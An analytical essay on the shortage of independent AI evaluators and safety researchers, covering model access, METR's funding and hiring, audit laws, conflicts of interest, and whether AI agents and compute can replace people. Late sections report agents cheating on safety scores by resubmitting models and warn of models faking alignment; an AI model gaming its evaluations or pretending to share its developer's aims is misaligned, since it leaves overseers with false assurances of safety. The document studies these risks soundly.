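SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had too little access to OpenAI's Astra model. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI agreed to five business days of testing before release, but SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment to fit that time. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

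Suppose a thorough evaluation takes three people 20 working days. In four days, the same three people could do only a fifth of the work. The evaluator would need 15 people to finish in that time, even if they could divide the work perfectly, and many of them might have little to do until the next release.

Developers decide who gets access to their models, so evaluators can't get more access just by paying. Testers often share a single connection to a model and quickly reach its usage limit, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with developers because access is voluntary.

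In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied 12 African evaluation projects and three international joint tests. They found that evaluators who designed tests but did not control the compute, data, funding and model access they needed were at most partly independent. In one joint test, Kenya's AI safety institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of it running the models itself, and more Kenyan researchers would not have changed that.

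When a developer cooperates, evaluators' access can grow faster than any workforce. METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on catastrophic risk, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

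### Test tasks

METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In the spring of 2026, only five of the 228 tasks in its suite took 16 hours or more. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. It was difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability because it had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. More staff running the same tasks would have done little to narrow that interval.

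Money can buy longer tasks only up to a point, because designing the tasks is harder to contract out than attempting them. If METR paid three people to attempt each of 100 tasks that take 40 hours, at an illustrative $150 an hour, it would spend $1.8 million on 12,000 hours of work. That is about six person-years, which many people working in parallel could complete within a few months.

METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks in November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So the stock of tasks can grow within months, but the work requires scarce staff. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results as a team of 11 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

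Some tasks also become more expensive as demand for them grows. Axios reports that clients asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder cybersecurity test that uses serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said the company would have to bid for it against the Russian and North Korean governments.

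### More money than people

In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to a tax filing cited by CNBC (2026). Its staff grew much more slowly. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described METR as a 30-person organisation in April. By August it had 35 people, according to a Business Insider report relayed by 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

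According to the same report, METR's highest advertised pay is $503,000 a year. In March, METR advertised a post for *Member of Technical Staff, Research* at $250,000 to $450,000, with more for exceptional candidates.

| Period | METR's staff | Money raised | Highest advertised pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | $13.6 million in the year | – |
| March–April 2026 | About 30 | – | $450,000 |
| August 2026 | 35 | About $71 million of commitments in six months | $503,000 |
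| October 2026 | Fewer than 50 | – | – |

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed and that talent was the real limit. She would ideally like the team to be many times larger. An earlier fundraising appeal under the name elizabethbarnes, however, said that fundraising partly limited recruitment because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. Donations have since removed much of that limit.

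Money rose more than fivefold while staff rose by perhaps half, which shows that METR has more money than it can quickly turn into staff. This doesn't establish that the supply of evaluators is almost fixed, because supply elasticity compares quantity with price, and METR's budget is not a price. The commitments may also cover several years. If each employee cost $1 million a year including overheads, for example, 35 people would take about two years to spend $71 million.

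Pay is a closer measure of price. Between spring and August, staff grew by about 17 percent and the highest advertised pay by 12 percent, which would give a supply elasticity of 1.4. This estimate is very rough, because the adverts may describe different jobs and the headcounts are rounded.

Even taken at face value, 1.4 is low for one small employer. In the first section's example, a buyer with a tenth of the market faced an elasticity of 9 even though total supply was fixed, because it could outbid other buyers. METR probably cannot outbid others so easily. Its rivals for staff include the developers, and if their pay rises just as fast, METR's offers become no more attractive. It may also find few candidates who meet its standards at any salary.

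#### Evaluators with paying customers

Other evaluators have grown faster. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. LMArena, which ranks models by users' preferences and sells evaluations to developers and other businesses, raised $150 million in January, and its customers were already spending at a rate of more than $30 million a year (LMArena 2026).

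Vals AI nearly quadrupled its staff within a year, which shows that an evaluator can grow this fast when it can hire from a large pool. But testing whether a model does legal or financial work well requires different skills from testing whether it would escape human control. Vals AI may also have hired some of its new staff from other evaluators.

Philanthropic funding is growing too. Epoch AI, which builds tests and studies compute, received $22.7 million from the funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, compared with $8.5 million in April 2025. If several nonprofits try to expand at once, they will compete for the same few people.

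### Why new evaluators take years

MATS Research, which trains people for careers in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found plenty of talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of people before quality suffers, so even organisations with money cannot grow quickly. They mainly hire people who need little supervision, and rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues.

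MATS describes the work as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS also chose the organisations, and it benefits when funders believe training is important. But the finding is consistent with what Barnes says about METR, and it helps explain why more applicants would not quickly increase the number of evaluators.

A small calculation shows how mentors limit growth. Suppose an organisation has 20 senior evaluators, each of whom can train two juniors at a time. Training takes three years, and half the juniors then stay as seniors. After three years the organisation has 40 seniors, a growth rate of about 26 percent a year. Offering juniors twice as much money changes nothing while every mentor is already training two. Paying enough to keep three quarters of them would raise the total to 50, but only at the end of the three years. (All these numbers are illustrations.)

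Training junior evaluators also takes time away from testing. A senior evaluator who spends one day a week with juniors has a fifth less time for models that are about to be released. The evaluations lost as a result are an adjustment cost for the organisation.

Some changes could help sooner. Organisations told MATS that three-month fellowships are often too short to identify people who can work independently. Some suggested four-week work trials purely for hiring, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates. These trials would help employers find overlooked people but would not create more mentors. MATS also found that some larger organisations had room to grow but were held back by limits on approved headcount, which managers could lift without training anyone.

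### Moving people who already work in AI

Developers can add safety staff fastest by reassigning their own employees. In 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, more than three times METR's entire staff.

MATS found that developers rely heavily on internal hiring for jobs that put safety research into practice, because experienced engineers who already know the developer's systems can be useful quickly. A nonprofit has no large engineering staff to draw on in this way. The supply of safety labour inside a developer is therefore much more responsive than the supply of independent evaluators, and evidence on one is a poor guide to the other.

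Large consulting firms are a possible exception. In September, Anthropic arranged to embed staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and will pay for their work directly. Accenture can move consultants from other clients, but the consultants still need to learn how to evaluate a frontier model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's conditions for outside evaluators include the expertise to notice when an evaluation fails, for example because a model is only pretending to share its developer's aims.

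### What happened to scientists' pay

No study has measured the supply elasticity of AI evaluators. The closest evidence is Goolsbee's finding that federal research money raised scientists' pay, especially in fields close to defence. He compared changes in federal research spending with the earnings of scientists and engineers from 1968 to 1994, controlling for differences between workers, such as education. The earnings data came from the Current Population Survey, a large survey of American households.

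Even the best older evidence, the earlier figures for physicists, allows a wide range of supply elasticities. Pay rose by 6.2 percent and federal spending by 11 percent. If total spending on physicists also rose by 11 percent, the amount of their work grew by about 4.5 percent and the elasticity was about 0.7. If total spending rose by only half as much, because private employers did not spend more, the whole increase went into pay and the elasticity was close to zero.

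A weakness of this method is that federal spending changes for the whole country at once, so anything else that raised demand for physicists in the same years could be mistaken for an effect of that spending. A defence build-up, for instance, may also lead private firms to hire more physicists.

Later work supports part of Goolsbee's argument. Lokshin and Mohnen (2013), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, found that a Dutch tax credit raised research workers' pay. But Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2023), in *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?*, found that British tax relief increased patents as well as research spending. If all the money had gone into higher pay, patents should not have risen. These studies suggest that the supply of research labour rises with funding, but by less than spending figures imply.

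AI evaluators are a much smaller and newer group than physicists, and demand for them is growing much faster. A model covering the next two years could reasonably try supply elasticities from 0.1 to 1, though this range is a judgement. The lower half seems more likely for people who can lead an evaluation of a frontier model.

### Demand created by law

A donor can wait until good evaluators are available, but a legal deadline is less flexible. An Illinois law passed in July 2026 will require annual audits from 2028. The audits will measure developers against their own promises. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, calls this a fairly light requirement, though stronger than any before it.

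A Massachusetts bill goes further and would require annual compliance audits and an independent evaluation of each model's catastrophic risks roughly every four months. Legislators were still negotiating its final text in November. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits of the largest developers' risk practices, but Irwin considers it unlikely to pass before the next Congress.

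California has so far not required audits, but in September its governor signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a register of auditors. An expert group was due to report in November on whether developers should have to accept embedded evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

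In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Anthropic has taken six embedded evaluators from METR. If all six companies took that many, they would need 36 people, and METR employed only 35 in August.

Six may also be too few. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. His company sells security services, but the comparison with large banks, which have whole teams of resident examiners, is fair.

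#### Queues and thinner audits

If a law requires more audits than evaluators can do, developers have to wait or evaluators have to do less work on each audit. Suppose evaluators can complete 10 full audits a year when a law passes, and the law requires 15. The table uses illustrative numbers to show both outcomes, with capacity either fixed or growing by 20 percent a year.

| Evaluator capacity | Start of requirement | Unfinished audits after 1, 2 and 3 years | Depth of each audit in those years if none may wait |
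|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | At once | 5, 10, 15 | 67%, 67%, 67% |
| Grows 20% a year | At once | 5, 8, 8.6 | 67%, 80%, 96% |
| Grows 20% a year | After two years | 0.6, 0, 0 | 96%, 100%, 100% |

Two years' notice almost removes the shortage if evaluators start hiring when the law passes. Illinois has given them about a year and a half's notice. Notice does not help if capacity cannot grow or, as with chips, if suppliers doubt that the law will last.

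The more likely outcome depends on what the law prohibits. If a developer may not release a model before its audit is complete, a queue for audits delays the release, and that delay could itself reduce risk. If the law only requires a report by a certain date, evaluators will probably do less thorough audits. SecureBio's shortened test of Astra shows how easily an evaluation can shrink to fit the time available.

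Audit prices could rise sharply, since a developer cannot cut back on an audit that the law requires. To increase evaluators' working time by 50 percent, their pay would have to be 1.5 times as high at a supply elasticity of 1, and 7.6 times as high at an elasticity of 0.2. Developers would probably accept a less thorough audit long before paying that much. Evaluators might also leave other work, such as inventing new tests, to do required audits. The number of audits would then rise while the quality of future tests fell.

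#### Entry by new evaluators

A mandate can also attract new firms. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, argue that "capacity follows funded demand". They write about Africa, Asia and Latin America, where they found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in ten years. Funders there rarely require any. Their organisation, Eticas, performs such audits, so it would gain from more demand, but the argument makes sense for a nonprofit or company that cannot keep trained auditors without regular contracts.

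They also cite a British government study that counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024, with more than 12,500 employees. Only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance. This much larger workforce could probably do some of the work that Illinois requires, such as comparing a company's promises with its records. Far fewer of its members could test whether a frontier model would help someone build a weapon. In another survey they cite, only 37 percent of people who considered themselves algorithm auditors had ever taken part in an audit.

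The elasticity of evaluator supply depends on what a law requires. A checklist audit can draw on accountants, lawyers and security consultants, so supply may respond within a year or two. A test of dangerous abilities needs people with rarer skills. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, divide audits into four levels of assurance and judge that the two highest are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Spending more on auditors cannot produce those audits today, though research may make them possible.

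Brundage and colleagues recommend a tiered accreditation programme, so that newcomers could qualify for simpler work first. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs told Irwin that she and Don Beyer are writing a bill under which the government would do some evaluations while independent organisations grow. Either approach would gain time, but government evaluators would come from the same small pool unless agencies trained their own.

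### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

If developers choose and pay their evaluators, new entrants may lower the quality of evaluations. Scholl's main example in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that did not get the rating it wanted could go to a more compliant competitor. Scholl expects AI auditors to compete the same way, by being fast and cheap while meeting only the government's minimum rules.

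The incentive is easy to write down. Suppose *F* is the value of an evaluator's future contracts with a developer and *p* is the extra chance of losing them if it writes a critical report. A lenient report brings a penalty *L* with probability *q*. Leniency pays if

*pF* > *qL*.

Suppose *F* is $5 million, *L* is $10 million and *q* is 20 percent, so the expected penalty for leniency is $2 million. If the law requires an audit and only one evaluator has a licence, the developer cannot go elsewhere, so *p* is zero and the evaluator does better financially by being honest. If new evaluators enter and *p* rises to 60 percent, a critical report costs the evaluator $3 million in expected business, so leniency becomes more profitable.

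Penalties may be much smaller than in this example. Scholl reports that the accountants of FTX, a collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000. With *F* at $5 million, even a certain fine of that size would deter an evaluator only if *p* were below 15 percent.

Evidence from credit ratings suggests that more competition among evaluators can make their evaluations less reliable. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, in a market that Moody's and S&P had dominated. As Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. The companies they rated also paid them, a conflict of interest similar to the one AI evaluators face when developers pay them, but the study does not prove that AI evaluators would behave the same way.

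However, a shortage of evaluators does not protect audit quality when audits are voluntary. A developer that dislikes a report can invite nobody next time, so *p* may be high even with a single evaluator. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want companies to let them back in. This is happening even though evaluators are scarce. The entry of new evaluators therefore threatens quality mainly once audits are mandatory.

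#### Independence without fees

Refusing payment from developers reduces an evaluator's conflicts of interest but does not remove them all. METR takes no fees from developers but accepts free use of their models. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Donors can also have interests. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a claim, which Protos had not verified, that some of METR's funding is connected to holders of Anthropic shares.

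Accenture is less independent of Anthropic. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluations, and NPR reports that the two also have a business relationship in which Accenture promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies. Anthropic has said that funding for evaluations should eventually come from a common pool or from government.

Publication rights also matter. According to Infobae, Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and only those in the lowest, including SecureBio, need its approval before they publish. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, may also say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified.

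Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

#### Assigning evaluators at random

If a public body assigned evaluators at random and paid them from a common pool, an evaluator would not lose future business by writing a critical report. In the formula above, *p* would be zero however many evaluators entered the market. Scholl objects that this would also remove the competitive reward for inventing better tests, which is supposed to be a main advantage of having several evaluators. A funder could reward better tests separately, though it would have to judge which ones were better.

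*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tests a similar reform of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others check some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the changes were made together, the experiment cannot show how much random assignment achieved alone. Pollution is also easier to recheck than the risk from an AI model.

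Rules that protect independence can make the shortage of evaluators worse. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. But former employees of developers are among the best recruits, and Barnes founded METR in the year she left OpenAI. If a fifth of an evaluator's new hires came from developers, and each had to wait a year, it would hire a fifth fewer people in the first year. A narrower rule that only kept people from auditing their former employer would reduce hiring much less.

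Random assignment also needs several evaluators who could do the same job. Enough firms may already exist for simpler audits. But by October, only METR had reached the tier required for access like that of Anthropic's employees, so there were no other evaluators to choose from for audits at that level.

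## Whether compute can replace evaluators and safety researchers

Training a senior evaluator takes years, while a developer that can find chips can start using them within months. If AI systems could do the work of evaluators and safety researchers, safety work would be limited by the supply of compute rather than the supply of people. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes this argument for research in general: once artificial researchers match human ones, adding compute to a field is much faster and cheaper than training more people for it. Much of the dispute over whether safety work can keep up with capability work is therefore about how easily compute can replace skilled people.

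### Tenfold compute, the same people

Economists describe substitution with a production function, a formula that gives output for any amounts of the inputs. With *K* units of compute and *E* skilled people, let

output = (0.5*K*^*q* + 0.5*E*^*q*)^(1/*q*).

The exponent *q* is below 1, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *q*). If compute *K* and the number of people *E* are both 1, output is 1. If compute then rises tenfold and the number of people stays the same, output is 1/(0.05 + 0.5) = 1.82 when *q* = −1 and (0.5 × 3.16 + 0.5)² = 4.33 when *q* = 0.5.

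| *q* | Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the compute | Output with 100 times the compute | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.77 | 5.99 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | None |

An elasticity below 1 means output has a ceiling, but the ceiling can be high. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers the reverse case, in which AI labour becomes unlimited while compute stays fixed. With *q* = −0.2, AI software progress would become about 30 times faster before the shortage of compute prevented further acceleration.

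The value of *q* also affects how much it matters that evaluators are slow to train. Suppose compute for safety work grows 3.3-fold a year for three years, to about 36 times its starting amount. Doubling the number of skilled people over the same period, instead of keeping it constant, raises output by 95 percent if *q* = −1 but only 12 percent if *q* = 0.5. A funder who expects the larger gain should pay for training now, while one who expects the smaller gain could reasonably spend most of the money on compute.

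A single *K* combines two uses of compute. Adding compute to run AI systems that do a researcher's job can replace people, while adding compute to run the experiments that researchers design may make each person more productive without replacing anyone. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat the two as separate inputs but found no data on how much developers spend on running AI researchers. They quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

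### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity for AI research as a whole. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. A company that keeps its costs as low as possible will choose

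ln(*K*/*E*) = σ ln(*w*/*r*) + a constant,

where *w* is pay, *r* is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, the company uses σ percent more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute an easy replacement for people.

They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and estimated an elasticity of −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

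The two versions give different results because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth, pay doubles, and a company ends up using 100 times as much compute per researcher. Pay has risen 20-fold relative to the price of compute, so σ is ln 100 ÷ ln 20, or about 1.5. But if the largest training run has also grown 300-fold, an experiment of that size costs 30 times as much as before, or 15 times as much relative to pay. The company can run only a third as many per researcher, so σ is ln 3 ÷ ln 15, or about 0.4. The same purchases suggest that compute is a good replacement for researchers in one version and a poor one in the other.

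Which version is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls this unclear. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. That favours the version with raw compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a reason to favour the other version, which is that much of the measured progress may come from a few innovations that have a greater effect in larger training runs.

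The data cannot settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of that regression, so the close fit is weak evidence for the estimate. The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile, since it dropped to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices another way. They call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies that more compute alone eventually stops helping.

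Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Cunningham, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues would like developers to randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, but acknowledge this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

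Doubling compute may be too small a change to ask managers about. In the formula above, twice the compute raises output by 33 percent with *q* = −1 and by 46 percent with *q* = 0.5, and few managers could tell those apart. Asking about ten times the compute would separate them much better, though managers would have less experience to base their answers on. Even good answers would describe AI research in general. Safety research may need smaller experiments or more judgement, and neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates separates it from other AI research.

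### Safety research with a score to improve

Experiments that use AI agents as researchers give more direct evidence about safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These behaviours included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

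Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score based on three to five safety tests. It could then see what the other agents had tried and try again, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours. For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

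For seven of the ten, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would therefore cost about $128, while one human idea could cost up to $1,200. (Neither figure includes the chips used to train the models.)

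Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The humans submitted an idea once and could not revise it, while the agents saw their scores and tried again. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's general abilities, which suggests that one attempt without feedback is a poor test of a researcher. Developers' own safety researchers might also do better with more time and resources.

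In a fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues ran the agents 30 times with a human idea as the starting point and 30 times without one, and performance was similar. On these problems, human guidance about which method to try seems to have added little. But people had already decided which behaviours mattered and checked that the tests measured them. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

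The researchers also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the result scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the same ten behaviours. The released version, which had Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72 percent. The early version had already received some safety training, and the audit covered only those ten behaviours. Two of the three researchers were at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, and Anthropic would benefit if automated safety research worked.

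The low cost depends partly on how quickly the agents could test an idea. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each of 150 tests took 24 hours instead of 30 minutes, running them on five chips would take a month. Many such projects would increase demand for already scarce chips.

### Research without a score

Agents did much worse when they had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model's data no longer resemble its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running AI models and separate credits for chips. The original authors then reviewed each agent's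 paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken chip environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable, but both papers got clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents dropped their best ideas after small, weak experiments, then spent days qualifying unimportant negative results instead of starting again.

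More compute would probably not have helped. Both agents finished with over half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent the whole amount in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes. In an earlier trial, however, agents without extended reasoning wrote even worse papers, so using more compute for reasoning did improve the work.

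Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, and better results would weaken the case against replacement.

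Chen et al. and Kirgis et al. both used Claude Opus 4.8 for their main experiments, so the model does not explain why their results differ. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Chen et al.'s agents could learn from a score after each attempt, while Kirgis et al.'s agents had to decide for themselves what counted as a good answer. Compute may therefore replace people easily in safety work that has a reliable score but poorly in work that does not.

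This could leave safety work further behind even if AI helps with both kinds of work. Chen and colleagues worry that capability will improve faster than safety because feedback on capability is easier to get. Suppose compute rises tenfold in both, with *q* = 0.5 for capability work and *q* = −1 for safety work. Safety output rises to 1.82 times its initial level and capability output to 4.33 times, so the ratio of safety to capability falls by 58 percent.

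### Producing results and checking them

A safety result is useful only if somebody can tell that it is right. Suppose one person can produce *p* results a year or check *c* of them, and that every result needs a check. A team that does both jobs gets *pc*/(*p* + *c*) checked results per person. If AI systems take over all the production and people only check, the team gets *c*. Its output has risen by a factor of

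1 + *c*/*p*.

If checking is ten times as fast as producing, automation raises output 11-fold. If checking takes as long as producing, output only doubles, however many AI researchers the team runs. The production function with *q* = −1 has the same ceiling.

People can check research quickly when a trusted test does most of the checking. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods. Spending two hours on each would have taken one person more than a year and a half of full-time work, but the test scores made it possible to look closely at only the few best. The agents also had to write a short paper about each method before they saw its results, which made their work easier to check.

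Other safety work has no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could fail even if the AI systems doing it are not trying to sabotage it. Important parts of the work are vague and hard to supervise, so the results may look convincing and still contain serious errors that both people and AI systems miss. A developer would then release a dangerous model believing that it was safe. This is worse than finding no solution, because a developer that knows it has failed can stop. The paper does not measure how often such errors occur.

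Some evidence suggests that AI systems can check research better than they can produce it. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers found many of the weaknesses that human experts later identified. The agents' own review process never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but it usually returned a "weak reject", which was milder than the experts' verdicts. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both of the agents' papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done as well. A better experiment would include both good and bad papers.

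### Harder tests for stronger models

Even a good automatic score becomes less useful as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model this problem for benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. A question of difficulty θ tells researchers most when θ is close to the ability *c* of the best models:

usefulness = φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*).

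The function φ is highest at zero, because a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, does not distinguish between them. The variable *z* measures how well developers or their models can anticipate a question, for instance because it appeared in training data. As *c* rises, only harder questions remain useful, and Esposito and Zhang argue that few people have the judgement to write them. In their model, the cost of a question rises at an increasing rate with its difficulty. If cost rose with the square of difficulty, for example, a budget that paid for 1,000 questions would pay for only 250 questions twice as hard.

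Esposito and Zhang assume this rising cost in their model; they did not measure it. They support the assumption with pay data for more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that hires experts to train and evaluate AI. The platform paid these experts, on average, about 15 to 25 percent more than they earned in their main jobs. This premium was 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after allowing for field, credentials and experience. The data suggest that people who can do the hardest tasks are scarce, but do not show how much their pay would have to rise to attract more of them, or whether an AI system could write the same questions.

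Whether compute can replace evaluators may depend on the kind of test. AI systems can probably write more versions of a test that people have already designed. Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers build a tool to turn a few examples of a newly found failure into a full evaluation. But somebody has to notice the failure first, and without a test for it, an AI researcher has no test result to improve.

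### AI systems as evaluators

Using AI systems as evaluators would greatly increase the number of tests that outside organisations could run. Whether it would add independent judgement is less clear, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose *J* evaluators are equally accurate and the correlation between any two evaluators' errors is ρ. Averaging their verdicts is then as good as averaging

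*J*/[1 + (*J* − 1)ρ]

evaluators whose errors are unrelated. Ten copies of one model with a correlation of 0.9 are worth only 1.1 independent evaluators. Ten different evaluators with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.7. These correlations are illustrations, and human evaluators who trained together and use the same methods would share some errors too.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds a related limit when AI models grade other models' answers. More questions make a single AI judge's grades more reliable only up to a point, because the judge's quirks do not average out. On three of four benchmarks, two judges with 30 questions each were more reliable than one judge could be with any number of questions. On the fourth, a single judge needed 153 questions to match them. Extra compute therefore seems more useful for adding a different judge than for giving the same judge more questions.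 Only a few companies build frontier models, though, so truly different judges may be hard to find.

In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and reviewed suspected cheating. The monitoring caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. The count would not include cheating that Claude Opus 4.8 failed to recognise. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and an agent that tried harder might manipulate the tests or the scoring.

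An outside organisation could reduce this problem by using one developer's model to test another's. It would still depend on a company in the same industry for its main tool, and it would need people who could tell when that tool was wrong. The evaluators best able to do this are already scarce, so AI systems would help most by taking over the routine parts of their work.

AI evaluators would also need access to the model they test. They can work day and night, so they might have completed more of the assessment that SecureBio had to shorten to fit into four days. But they would reach the model's usage limits sooner, and only the developer can raise those limits.
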